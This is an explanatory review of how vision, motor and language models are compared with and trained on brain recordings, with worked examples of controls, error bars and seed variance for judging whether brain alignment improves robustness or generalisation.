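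The 90% seems to conflict with an estimate by Patrick Mineault, lead author of *Cognitive Dark Matter*. In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, Mineault (2026) writes that networks account for only about half of the variance in the inferior temporal cortex, and that scores have barely moved in ten years. The two figures are measured against different ceilings. If one monkey's neurons explained 55% of the variance in another's, a model that explained 50% would reach 91% of the brain-to-brain ceiling and still leave half the variance unexplained. For a general model of the species, the brain-to-brain ceiling seems fairer, because such a model shouldn't be expected to predict one monkey's quirks. A score of 90% against that ceiling also suggests that researchers have little more to learn from the familiar benchmarks, as Feather and colleagues conclude.

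### Predicting the model from the brain

The match between vision models and the inferior temporal cortex looks much less settled when the regression is reversed. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) used the responses of macaque neurons to predict the activity of individual units in vision models. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026.

The direction of the regression can change the score. Suppose a network has three independent units, one for an object's shape, one for its texture and one for the background, while the recorded neurons respond only to shape. A regression from the network to the neurons gives the texture and background units a weight of zero and predicts the neurons perfectly. The ordinary score uses this direction, so it never penalises a network for representing features the brain lacks. A regression from the neurons to the network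 predicts the shape unit perfectly and the other two not at all, so on average it explains a third of the variance in the network's units.

*Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (York University, 2026) reports that models that explained about half of the variance in monkey neurons often contained units whose responses could not be predicted from those neurons. Two monkeys' neurons, however, predicted each other equally well. The study used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object against various backgrounds, and another 300 in styles such as outlines and drawings.

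The comparison between monkeys makes it unlikely that the asymmetry is just noise. But electrodes reach only a sample of neurons, so some of the unmatched units may have counterparts that nobody recorded.

Muzellec and Kar distinguish "common" units, which the neurons predict, from "unique" ones, which they don't. The common units also matter more for behaviour. *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, a related analysis, found that the tenth of units that best matched monkey neurons were better than the worst-matched tenth at predicting how well people and macaques told objects apart. This is some of the better evidence that brain scores measure something useful, because it links the neural match to an independent measurement. It doesn't yet show whether a network would work better with more common units or fewer unique ones.

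Mineault suggests that the unique units may represent brittle features, patterns that help a network classify its training images but don't help it generalise. As evidence, he cites Muzellec and Kar's finding that neurons predict networks better when the networks are trained to resist adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause mistakes. If he is right, removing these features could improve robustness more than adding brain-like ones.

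*Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) describes an experiment close to this. It adds a training penalty that controls how fast the variance in a network's activity falls from one dimension to the next. If variance falls as 1/*n*^α, the tenth dimension carries a tenth as much as the first when α is 1, and a hundredth when α is 2. Raising α lowered the standard brain-alignment score, which measures how well a network predicts neurons, but made the networks easier to predict from neurons. A combined score, which also penalises any gap between the two directions, rose from about 20% to 31%.

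### Which dimensions a model recovers

Prediction accuracy also averages over different kinds of error. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) asked in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* which parts of a brain's response a model predicts correctly. They used data from the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, who had each seen the same 515 photographs at least three times.

For one visual region in one person, they split the repeated showings into two halves and predicted each half from the other. The patterns of activity that this recovered reliably became reference dimensions, each with a weight ω that reflects how reliably it reappeared. They then predicted the same region from an AI model, or from another person's brain, and measured how fully the predictions contained each dimension, as a number *c* from 0 to 1. Coverage of the leading *k* dimensions is the weighted average

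(ω₁*c*₁ + … + ωₖ*c*ₖ) / (ω₁ + … + ωₖ)

Suppose a brain response has three dimensions, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Another person's brain recovers 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 of them, respectively, for a weighted coverage of 0.92. A model recovers 0.95, 0.40 and 0.10, for a coverage of 0.70. If the first dimension dominates the response, the model may predict the response nearly as accurately as the other brain does while missing most of the other two dimensions.

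In the real data, another person's brain covered 0.96 of the leading dimension and 0.87 of the leading ten. Nakamura and colleagues found 29 cases in which a network trained on ImageNet and a random network with the same architecture had accuracies within 0.01 of each other. In 23 of these cases, the networks' average coverage differed by more than it did in 90% of comparisons between equally accurate human brains. The trained network had the higher coverage in 21 of those 23.

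Both sides can cite this result. Accuracy did not distinguish trained networks from random ones, as critics would expect, but training did make the networks recover more of what human brains have in common. The analysis includes only early and intermediate visual areas, and Nakamura and colleagues warn that even high coverage does not make a whole model brain-like.

Another way to separate tied models is to choose images on which they disagree. Most ordinary photographs don't work well for this because they show an animal's shape, texture and usual surroundings together, so models that rely on different cues make the same predictions. A review by Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte, described in the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026), recommends designing or selecting "controversial stimuli" for which competing models predict different responses. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in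 *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, took a related approach with images made to test what an encoding model has learned about a neuron. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that leading models seemed to predict neurons' responses equally well, but differences appeared when researchers used the models to make images intended to control the neurons' firing and showed them to monkeys. This is a much harder test than predicting responses to more photographs, because a model has to predict correctly how changing an image would change a neuron's response.

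### Prediction and explanation

Organisations including Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink have released or begun building large models of brain activity this year. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) puts the investment at tens of millions of dollars. In November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Bing Wen Brunton and Mineault about whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation requires also modelling the body.

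Following Huh and colleagues, Mineault expects capable networks and brains to converge by default, so he finds the places where they diverge the most interesting to study. He does not treat a high score as proof that a model is brain-like. If the convergence were complete, neuroscientists could wait for better AI and study that instead of the brain. He thinks the evidence rules this out for vision, where gains in model accuracy have stopped improving the match to neurons, and he suspects that the remaining differences help explain the brain's robustness.

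He also suggests a way to reconcile the reverse prediction results with reports that networks and brains share a small set of universal dimensions. Methods that weight each dimension by its variance mainly measure the few with the most variance, which may well be shared. Networks can have many more dimensions that each carry little variance and have no match in the brain, and these methods would barely detect them.

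Feather and colleagues make a stronger case for prediction. Handcrafted models that were easy to interpret have repeatedly predicted neural responses worse than trained networks, and researchers can inspect every computation in a network, which they cannot do in a brain. Feather and colleagues also address the worry that scores will lose their meaning once people optimise them. They reply that scores have levelled off or fallen as AI has improved, so nobody has found an easy way to game them. The work on steering weights has weakened that reply since 2025. The reply also concerns models that developers built for other purposes, whereas training a model directly on brain data optimises the score much more strongly.

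The evidence supports similarity between networks and brains in some dimensions and for some stimuli, but not the claim that they work by the same mechanism. For example, they appear to learn differently. In research published by Meta, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues compared brain activity with backpropagated gradients, the error signals used to adjust a network's weights during training. The order in which a network computes these signals and their arrangement across its layers did not match the brain's hierarchy. The researchers conclude that networks and brains may represent similar things but probably learn them by fundamentally different means.

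The choice of score therefore affects what a model learns when developers train it on brain data. A penalty based only on how well the model predicts the brain would encourage it to learn information in the recordings, including slow drift and sentence length if nobody removes them. It would not discourage the features that Muzellec and Kar found in networks but not in monkeys.

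## How to test whether brain alignment improves generalisation

A model trained on brain recordings may get better only at predicting brain activity, or it may get better at other tasks for reasons that have little to do with brains. Readers of these experiments therefore need to know what kind of improvement the researchers measured and what they compared it with.

### Kinds of generalisation

Generalisation is how well a model performs on material it was not trained on. The mildest test uses new examples of the same kind, such as unseen photographs from the same collection. A robustness test keeps the task but damages the input, either with corruptions such as blur or with adversarial changes. Other tests change the task, as when a speech model trained to transcribe words is tested on recognising emotions, or the domain, as when a model trained on news is tested on medical notes. *State-of-the-art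 generalisation research in NLP* (2022) lists robustness, cross-task and cross-domain generalisation among six main types in language research.

A model that generalises well to one data set may not generalise well to another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained language models to judge how one sentence relates to another, then tested them on seven other data sets for the same task. One model scored 86% on one of these and 50%, which is chance, on another. Boglioni and colleagues also separate generalisation from ordinary accuracy. For example, brain training might raise a vision model's score from 80% to 83% on clean photographs and from 60% to 63% on blurred ones. If models that score 83% on clean photographs usually score 63% on blurred ones, the model has improved but is no more robust than its accuracy would predict.

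Whether a test image is unfamiliar depends on the model's training data. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that image collections scraped from the web already contain blur and compression damage, so a standard corruption test may contain nothing new for a model trained on them. Blur is still a fair test for a small network trained only on clean photographs.

Theory gives some idea of where gains should appear. *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?* (Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow, 2026) analyses a simplified linear model in which brain data helps by indicating which input features to ignore. When data is plentiful in this model, brain recordings improve performance only on inputs that vary in ways the recorded activity ignores. Training on brain data could therefore help with noisy images but not clean ones, and the theory predicts that it would harm performance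 on some adversarial inputs.

### Four explanations of a gain

If a brain-trained model beats the original, one explanation is brain-specific content: the recordings contain information about how a brain represents these pictures or sentences, and the model learned something useful from it that other training targets don't supply. Only this explanation gives developers a reason to collect brain data.

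Regularisation alone could produce the same gain. Regularisation is any restraint that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely, such as the penalty on large weights in ridge regression. Training a network to match a second target also restrains it, even if the target is meaningless. Lewis and colleagues calculate that brain data unrelated to the task can still give a small benefit this way.

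The gain might also come from extra training, text or parameters. A brain-trained model has often had more training than the original, and a brain-trained language model has also processed the stories that people read in the scanner. Predicting brain responses requires at least one additional layer, which developers can discard afterwards. Some methods also insert small trainable adapters, which remain part of the model.

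### From correlation to a substitute target

The weakest design correlates brain scores with performance across existing models, which rules out none of the four explanations. Training a model on brain data is a stronger design, but it also rules out none of them if researchers compare the trained model only with the original.

A shuffled control narrows down the possible explanations for an improvement. Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs*, randomly reassigned monkeys' neural responses to different images. Each neuron kept its distribution of firing rates, but its activity no longer carried information about the image. If everything else is the same, a difference between training on real and shuffled data cannot come from extra training, extra text, added parameters or any regularising effect that depends only on the statistics of the recordings.

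The method of shuffling brain data for a control has to suit the data. *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control* (Kapitonova and Ball, 2026) trained networks to move a simulated arm, using recordings from the motor cortex of three monkeys. It shuffled the data by reassigning whole recordings to different arm movements, which kept the order of events within each recording. Shuffled data can still do harm, because it forces a network towards a target that conflicts with its task. One network's median error was 24 mm² with no brain data and 39 mm² with shuffled data. A network trained on real recordings could therefore beat the shuffled control without improving on the original model, so the original model's score should always be reported alongside the control's.

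A non-brain substitute is a training target that still depends on the stimulus but doesn't come from brain recordings. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, started from a neural regulariser, a training penalty that pushes a vision network to represent images as similar when mouse visual cortex does. They replaced the neural similarities with similarities computed from pixels and got comparable robustness. The two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.83 before the researchers simplified the pixel version with a threshold. When a substitute works as well as the recordings, the gain may well come from real structure in the stimuli, but developers can find that structure without brain data.

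Brain data that beats one substitute may not beat another. Kapitonova and Ball tried several, including synthetic neural activity and the monkeys' recorded hand movements. The real recordings gave the lowest median error in 10 of 18 comparisons, and the hand movements did in the other 8. But when the researchers pooled the results, the recordings did significantly better on two of the three sets of targets.

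### A worked example

The scores below are invented. All the models except the base model receive the same amount of additional training, the same stimuli and the same added parameters.

| Model | Score | Gain over base |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60 | – |
| Trained on shuffled brain data | 64 | 4 |
| Trained on a non-brain target | 65 | 5 |
| Trained on real brain data | 66 | 6 |

Shuffling the data removed the information about which response belonged to which stimulus, yet training on it still produced 4 of the 6 points. If the shuffle broke that link completely, at most 2 points depend on the real pairing. The true figure could be lower, because a harmless random target might have scored more than 64. The brain data beat the substitute by only 1 point. Saying that brain training raised the score by 6 points would be accurate but would greatly overstate the brain's contribution.

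Whether that 1 point means anything depends partly on the size of the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score as

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* the number of questions. For 66% on 1,000 questions this is 1.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 69%.

Comparing the two models question by question is more precise. Suppose the brain-trained model is right on 118 questions that the substitute model gets wrong, and wrong on 108 that the substitute model gets right. That difference of 10 questions out of 1,000 is the 1-point difference in their scores. If the models were equally good, each of these 226 disagreements would be like a fair coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 55% of the time. At the same rate of disagreement, a 1-point difference would need about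 8,700 questions to reach the usual threshold for significance, and the 2-point difference from the shuffled control would need about 2,200. The 6-point gain over the base model is well past the threshold with 1,000 questions.

These figures assume that the questions are independent. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. Language models can also answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that this variation typically adds more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging several answers to each question can reveal much smaller differences.

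Even a huge test measures only the particular models tested. Training also involves chance, because a random seed sets the starting values of new weights and the order of the examples. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) likens repeating a run with a new seed to measuring one object twice to learn how precise the ruler is. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) trained one language model with five seeds on each of 13 tasks, and the standard deviation of the scores ranged from 0.07 to 18 points depending on the task.

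If the standard deviation between seeds is 1.5 points and researchers train each version five times, the difference between the averages must be about 2.2 points to be significant. With 20 seeds per version, a 1-point difference is just significant. If the standard deviation is only 0.3 points, a 1-point difference is significant with five seeds per version.

Tuning can also make a method look better than it is. If 40 settings are equally good and each score has a random error of 0.5 points, the best score will be about 1 point too high. Kapitonova and Ball tried 40 strengths of the brain penalty, so for their statistical tests they chose the strength using 50 random seeds and evaluated it with 50 others. They also tried the same 40 strengths for the controls.

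### Removing brain-related information

Researchers can also make a model less brain-like and check whether it gets worse. They need a control with the same extra training, text and parameters to rule these out as causes. If only the less brain-like model gets worse, that would suggest the original model was using something it shared with the brain.

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, give a language model two prediction layers, one for words and one for the fMRI responses of people reading the same text. They reverse the error signal from the brain layer, so training makes the model worse at predicting brain responses, while the word layer keeps word prediction steady. They train a control model the same way, but with the scans in a scrambled order. They accept a comparison only if the two models predict words about equally well and differ significantly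 in brain alignment. They report that the less brain-aligned models do worse on language tests.

A model that can no longer predict brain activity has probably also lost some information about the text or images themselves. Brain activity during reading varies with word meaning, grammar and sentence length, and activity in visual cortex varies with edges and textures. Losing some of this information would make the model worse even if resembling a brain had no value in itself. Scrambled scans don't control for this, because they have no systematic relation to the text, so the training has nothing in particular to remove. Checking word prediction helps, but a model could still have lost knowledge of grammar that the test passages rarely require.

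Removal methods can also be inaccurate. Many of them train a classifier to detect the unwanted information and then delete whatever the classifier relies on. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that such a classifier can rely on features that are only correlated with that information, even when the right features would give perfect accuracy. Suppose a model has two independent features with equal variance, one specific to the brain and one for ordinary word meaning, and the classifier gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.6. Deleting that combination removes 36% of the variance in word meaning and leaves 36% of the variance in the brain-specific feature. Kumar and colleagues also found failures in adversarial removal, the family of methods that Merlin and Toneva use.

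*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) demonstrates two checks. The first is to remove an equal number of random directions from the model's activity for comparison. Removing grammatical relations from BERT with an older method cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 9%, but random removal cut it to 5%. With a more precise method, accuracy fell to 79%, while random removal left it at 94%. The second check is to restore the deleted information and see whether performance recovers. *MANCE* (2026) adds a measure of damage to control concepts, which the removal should leave intact. For a model made less brain-like, researchers could restore only word meanings and grammatical labels. If performance recovered, the drop would have come from losing ordinary linguistic information.

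### Varying the dose

A dose-response test varies the amount of brain data, or the strength of the brain penalty, and measures how the benefit changes. A consistent trend makes it unlikely that one lucky setting produced the gain. It does not rule out regularisation or extra training as the cause, because their effects can also grow with the dose, so researchers need to run the controls over the same range of doses. The best evidence that the gain depends on information specific to the brain would be an advantage over the shuffled and substitute targets that grows as researchers add recordings. The test also needs to measure capability. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* varies the amount of brain data but measures brain alignment, so its results cannot settle whether more alignment makes a model more capable.

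The benefit need not rise in a straight line. Lewis and colleagues express the value of brain data as the number of extra labelled examples that would improve the model equally. When labelled examples are plentiful, their equation simplifies to

value = *V* × *n*/(*n* + *K*)

where *n* is the amount of brain data, *V* is the most it can ever be worth and *K* is the amount that gives half of *V*. If *K* is 100 hours, then 100 hours of recordings give 50% of the possible benefit, 300 hours give 75% and 900 hours give 90%. *V* shrinks as the task depends more on features that the recordings miss. A benefit that levels off is therefore compatible with brain-specific content, at least in this linear theory.

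### A checklist

- In what way was the test material new to the model, and did the gain appear on more than one test?
- Did performance on unfamiliar material improve by more than ordinary accuracy would predict?
- Did the controls have the same training, text, added parameters and tuning?
- Did real recordings beat shuffled ones, and did the shuffled ones do any harm?
- Did real recordings beat a good target that needs no brain?
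- Is the remaining difference large compared with the error from the test's size and the spread between seeds?
- If researchers removed brain-related information, did ordinary linguistic or visual information survive?
- Does the lead over the controls grow with more brain data?

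## Vision models trained on neural recordings

Most attempts to improve an AI model with brain recordings have involved vision, and several build on a 2019 experiment with mice. These attempts usually aim more for robustness than for accuracy. An image classifier that does well on clear photographs may fail when someone adds speckle or makes an adversarial change too slight for a person to notice. People still recognize such images easily, and researchers hope a network will gain some of this tolerance if it represents images as an animal's visual cortex does.

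### How a neural regulariser works

The usual tool is a neural regulariser, which adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × mismatch

The task loss measures the network's errors in labelling images. The mismatch measures how much the network and the brain differ in which images they represent as similar, and λ sets the weight of the mismatch.

To measure how alike two images are to a brain or a network, researchers take the pattern of activity that each image produces, subtract the average pattern, and compute the cosine of the angle between the results. This runs from −1 to 1. For a pair of images with similarity *b* in the brain and *s* in the network, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, define the mismatch as

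(arctanh *s* − arctanh *b*)²

The arctanh function stretches the ends of the scale, so the same error by the network adds a larger penalty when the brain treats two images as nearly identical or as opposites. If *b* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.5, the mismatch is 0.30. If *b* is 0.3 and *s* is 0, the gap is the same size but the mismatch is only 0.10.

Training alternates between labelled images and pairs of images that the animals saw, so the labelled images need not be ones the animals saw. The network needs no recordings once it is trained. Li and colleagues could instead have trained the network to predict neural responses through a regression, but they considered similarities the tighter constraint. A regression can make the same predictions from two networks that differ in which images they represent as similar.

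### From mouse cortex to pixels

Li and colleagues showed mice 5,100 grey photographs while recording about 8,000 neurons at a time in primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision. The mice saw 100 of the photographs ten times and the rest once. Neurons responded so variably that similarities between the responses to different photographs, when computed from single showings, correlated at only 0.39 with those averaged over repeats. They therefore trained a small network to predict each neuron's response from the photograph, the mouse's pupil and its running speed. Similarities computed from these denoised predictions correlated at 0.73 with the averaged ones, and became the training target for the vision model.

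They then trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Under the heaviest noise, the mouse-trained network labelled about 50% of images correctly, compared with about 20% for an ordinary one, but it was slightly less accurate on clean images. Using the raw recordings as the target did not produce the same improvement. Shuffled similarities and similarities from VGG, an ordinary vision network, each produced part of it.

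Li and colleagues tested each network on adversarial images by looking for the smallest change to an image that made the network mislabel it. The table shows the median size of this change over 1,000 images, where size means the largest change to any one pixel. A higher number means a more robust network.

| Training | Smallest change that fools the network |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0025 |
| With VGG similarities | 0.0028 |
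| With shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 |
| With mouse similarities | 0.0034 |
| Adversarial training, no brain data | 0.029 |

Mouse similarities raised the figure by 0.0009, and shuffled ones raised it by 0.0005, so less than half of the gain depended on the real pairing of images and responses. Adversarial training, which teaches a network on images altered to fool it, did more than eight times as well as the mouse data. Li and colleagues point out that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and protects mainly against the type of change used in training, while their method helped on several measures.

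Later work has offered a simpler explanation for the mouse result. Attias and colleagues replaced the mouse similarities with ones computed from pixels, which helped against random noise and one kind of adversarial attack but not against another. They then simplified the target, setting it to almost 1 for pairs with a pixel similarity above 0.8, almost −1 for pairs below −0.8, and 0 for all other pairs. This taught the network to treat near-duplicates as the same image and nearly everything else as unrelated. The simplified target worked as well as the mouse data against noise and both attacks. Neither target helped against a third attack, SimBA, which alters an image step by step and keeps the changes that lower the network's confidence. Even 100 images were enough for a useful gain.

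Both targets seem to work by making networks rely on coarse patterns instead of fine detail. Attias and colleagues found that their networks improved most on images with fine-grained corruptions, and that the changes needed to fool the networks contained relatively more coarse structure. They cite a 2023 study by Li and several of the original team that found the same reliance on coarse patterns in networks trained with neural data. The mice had seen photographs of only 64 by 36 pixels, so their responses could not have conveyed much fine detail.

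The mouse recordings still had some value, because Attias and colleagues found a substitute for them by studying why they worked. But developers who want this kind of robustness can now get it from the pixels of the images, without neural recordings.

### Monkey V1 and the shuffled recordings

*Improved object recognition using neural networks trained to mimic the brain's statistical properties* (Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues, 2019) added a similarity penalty based on recordings from macaque visual cortex. Pirlot and colleagues report that accuracy improved here too, though only slightly, and that the networks coped better with wrong labels in their training data. The benefit seemed to come from the overall statistics of the recordings rather than the response to each image.

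Pirlot and colleagues suspected that the similarity penalty limited the method, because it forces a whole layer of the network to resemble about 100 recorded neurons, some of them unreliable, that respond to only part of the visual field. They instead used two small networks, one to transform the vision network's activity and one to transform the recordings, and trained all three networks to make the two outputs correlate. This lets the method ignore noisy neurons and parts of the layer with no counterpart in the recordings. The data came from V1 in three anaesthetised monkeys shown 956 images.

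On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, accuracy rose from 47.4% to 52.3%, compared with 49.5% at best for Federer's method. The network's mistakes also became more reasonable. For example, it more often confused a mouse with a hamster than with something unrelated. But shuffled recordings came within 0.4 percentage points of the real ones, so at least 4.5 of the 4.9 points did not depend on the monkeys' responses to particular images. Random numbers did almost as well. The gain was also much smaller in ResNet-50, a stronger network, where accuracy rose from 68.1% to 68.6% at best and fell when the brain penalty was large.

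Training on real recordings protected networks against adversarial images better than training on shuffled ones, and Pirlot and colleagues conclude that the detailed responses contribute to robustness. Their supplementary results make this less certain, because networks trained towards random numbers overtook those trained on real recordings as the attacks got stronger. Under strong attacks, the networks trained towards random numbers also did better than those trained on shuffled recordings. Pirlot and colleagues suspect that the mismatched responses interfere with what the network is learning. The gap between real and shuffled recordings may therefore be partly due to the shuffled ones making networks less robust. Pirlot and colleagues also used an attack that alters the image in a single step, which is much easier to resist than the repeated searches that Li and colleagues ran.

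### Inferior temporal cortex

The inferior temporal cortex is a more promising source of recordings than V1. V1 mostly registers edges and other simple features, so pixel similarities resemble its responses. They are less likely to resemble the responses of the inferior temporal cortex, which represents whole objects. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) trained a network called CORnet-S to match this region in macaques. They report that the network became more robust to adversarial images and recognised objects more as people do.

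*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey led by Patrick Mineault, lists the effects of the main methods. Its figures for the work by Dapello and colleagues come from 188 neurons and 2,880 images.

| Brain data | Method | Test | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse V1, 8,000 neurons | Similarity penalty | Noise, CIFAR-10 | 22.5% |
| Mouse V1, 8,000 neurons | Similarity penalty | Noise, CIFAR-100 | 12.9% |
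| Macaque inferior temporal, 188 neurons | Similarity penalty | Adversarial, same kind of images | 13.3% to 20.9% |
| Macaque inferior temporal, 188 neurons | Similarity penalty | Adversarial, other photographs | 9.6% to 11.1% |
| Macaque V1, 458 neurons | Predicting neurons during training | Corrupted photographs | 9.0% |
| Macaque V1, 102 neurons | Fixed model of V1 as the first layers | Strong adversarial, ImageNet | 18.1% to 37.1% |

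The rows can't be ranked against each other because the networks, images and attack strengths differ. The last row shows the largest gains, but there the brain was a guide for the network's design rather than a training target. Dapello's gains were smaller on photographs unlike those the monkeys had seen, though this comparison is rough because the attack strengths also differed. Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025), in *BIRD*, also say that gains from neural data fade outside the kinds of images used in the recordings.

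These neurons may also provide only limited robustness. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) describes a way to search for small image changes that strongly alter the response of single sites in the monkey inferior temporal cortex. If adversarially trained networks do already match these neurons, monkeys must get some of their robustness in other ways, perhaps by combining many neurons or looking for longer, and training a network to copy the responses of single sites to clean photographs would not capture it.

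### Brain data against ordinary defences

All the gains in the table are relative to networks without special defences. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* criticises this baseline because a developer who cares about robustness would already be using adversarial training.

The survey tests the method under ideal conditions by replacing the brain with an adversarially trained artificial network, the teacher, which can supply unlimited noise-free activity. On a small artificial data set, a student network trained only on the teacher's labels classified 45% of adversarial inputs correctly. A student that also matched the teacher's internal similarities reached 62% without training on any adversarial inputs. A student that was itself adversarially trained reached 68%, and combining the two methods added up to 1 percentage point.

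The jump from 45% to 62% shows that a similarity penalty can transfer robustness if the target contains it. The last percentage point matters more to developers, and the survey estimates that doubling the computing power used for adversarial training would yield about the same gain. In a further test on CIFAR-10, noise in the teacher's activity reduced and eventually eliminated the benefit, and real recordings are both noisy and scarce.

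Pogoncheff and Beyeler drew on research into brain-like representations to develop a practical method that uses artificial networks as teachers and needs no brain recordings. The teachers had learned to handle blur, noise and other corruptions on one set of photographs. The researchers then trained students only on clean images from a harder set, while also training them to match the similarities in the teacher's internal representations. With CIFAR-10 teachers and CIFAR-100 students, accuracy over clean and corrupted images rose by an average of 4.5 percentage points. That closed about a third of the gap to students trained directly on corrupted images, twice as much as the next best method. In another test, the student was 25 times larger than its teacher.

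### Human recordings

More recent studies use human data. ReAlnet, which Lu, Wang and Golomb published in *Communications Biology* in February 2026, is a vision network trained to predict people's EEG responses to images. According to Kapitonova and Ball, this training made it more similar to human brain activity and behaviour. They also cite a 2025 study in which fMRI data improved robustness, with the size of the gain depending on the brain area, and a 2026 study in which fMRI data improved generalisation to new visual categories.

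*Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment* compared an fMRI version of ReAlnet with EEG recordings from ten other people. This version matched the recordings better than the original network did, and better than a control trained without brain alignment. It had therefore learned something that different people's brains share and that more than one recording method can detect. The comparison measured similarity to brains, so it does not show that the network is better at vision. Because the control had no brain target, it is also unclear whether an artificial target would have worked as well.

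### Robots and the motor cortex

The best evidence that neural recordings help because of their brain-specific content comes from outside vision. Kapitonova and Ball trained networks to move a simulated arm. They found that using monkey motor cortex recordings in training reduced the median error by 13% to 73% compared with training on the task alone. For reaches in directions absent from both the recordings and the training, the error fell by 13% to 66%. Real recordings also worked better than shuffled ones throughout.

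The researchers also looked for a mechanism. In motor cortex, similar patterns of activity tend to change in similar ways from one moment to the next, which may protect movement from noise. Tangling occurs when similar internal states in a network lead in very different directions. Training on the recordings reduced tangling by 48% to 68%, although the training did not directly target it. The trained networks were also more robust to noisy feedback from the arm.

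However, every alternative target also reduced tangling. For one of the three monkeys, training on its recorded hand movements reduced tangling more than training on its neural data did. With noisy feedback, neural data significantly outperformed hand movements for only one monkey. The neural data may contain something that the movements lack, but training on hand movements provides much of the same benefit.

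Jadhav (2026), in *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions*, applied the idea to the codes a robot model uses to represent actions. Moto, an existing robot model, compresses the change between two video frames into a few codes from a set of 128, and later uses those codes to act. Its training doesn't determine which motions should share a code. Two runs with different random seeds grouped the same motions in almost unrelated ways, with an agreement of 0.001 on a scale where 0 is chance. Jadhav used this freedom to impose a grouping derived from recordings of one macaque's ventral premotor cortex, an area involved in planning hand actions, while the animal drew shapes.

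On five shapes left out of the brain penalty, the similarity between the brain-trained robot model's codes and the monkey's brain activity was 0.52. Models without brain training scored 0.20 to 0.26, and targets based on random transformations of the pen's path, on descriptions of the shapes or on random numbers all scored below zero. However, shuffled brain data scored 0.41, and the pen's initial direction, which required no training, scored 0.65, higher than the brain-trained model.

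Jadhav acknowledges that each target had only one training run and that the shuffled data accidentally included patterns from some of the shapes kept for testing, so the gap between 0.52 and 0.41 is hard to interpret. Brain training also raised the error in reconstructing video frames by 76%, although much of that increase came from imposing any target. Nothing yet shows that the robot handles objects better. Jadhav has decided in advance that he will credit the brain data only if the brain-trained robot beats both robots trained without a prior, by more than those two differ from each other, and then beats one trained on pen movements.

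### How much of the benefit needs a brain

Neural recordings add very little accuracy. In the experiment by Pirlot and colleagues, real recordings accounted for at most 0.4 points of the 4.9-point gain, and a stronger network hardly gained at all. Training on mouse recordings improved robustness to noise clearly more than training on shuffled recordings, but a rule based on pixels did as well. Recordings from the inferior temporal cortex and the motor cortex may help more, but nobody has shown that they improve a vision system that already has a strong defence, or a robot working outside a simulation.

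Cost sets another hurdle. In the linear theory of Lewis and colleagues, with a large budget, recordings are worth collecting only if

(*c*ₗ / *c*ᵣ) × *g* × *h* > 1

where *c*ₗ is the cost of labelling one image, *c*ᵣ is the cost of recording one brain response, *g* is the share of input dimensions that the recorded brain activity ignores, and *h* is how hard the task is to learn compared with the brain's responses. If a recording costs 20 times as much as a label and the brain activity ignores 90% of the dimensions, *h* must be above 22. Even when the condition holds, the theory recommends only a small amount of brain data alongside the labels.

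An experiment on the inferior temporal cortex could settle whether training vision models on neural recordings has a benefit specific to brains. Researchers would give several copies of a modern vision network the same adversarial training, then add a different similarity target to each: real recordings, shuffled recordings, thresholded pixels, a robust artificial teacher, and people's own judgements of which images are alike. Every target would get the same amount of tuning, and the tests would use attacks and kinds of images not used in the tuning or the recordings. Real recordings would have a brain-specific benefit if they beat every other target and their lead grew with more neurons. The survey's simulation suggests a difference of about 1 percentage point, so the experiment would need thousands of test images and many random seeds.

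The choice of images also matters. Researchers have mostly recorded responses to clean photographs, hoping that networks trained on those responses will also become robust. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* recommends showing animals adversarial images too and measuring how the responses change at each stage of vision. These recordings could show where the brain discards the adversarial change, if it does, so that a network could be trained to copy that step.

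## Language and multimodal models trained on brain data

Training vision models on neural recordings has mainly improved their robustness, and simpler training targets have often worked just as well. Researchers who train speech and language models on brain data report gains in speech understanding, grammar and logical reasoning. Nearly all of them use fMRI, and most of their models are small by current standards.

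### How brain-tuning works

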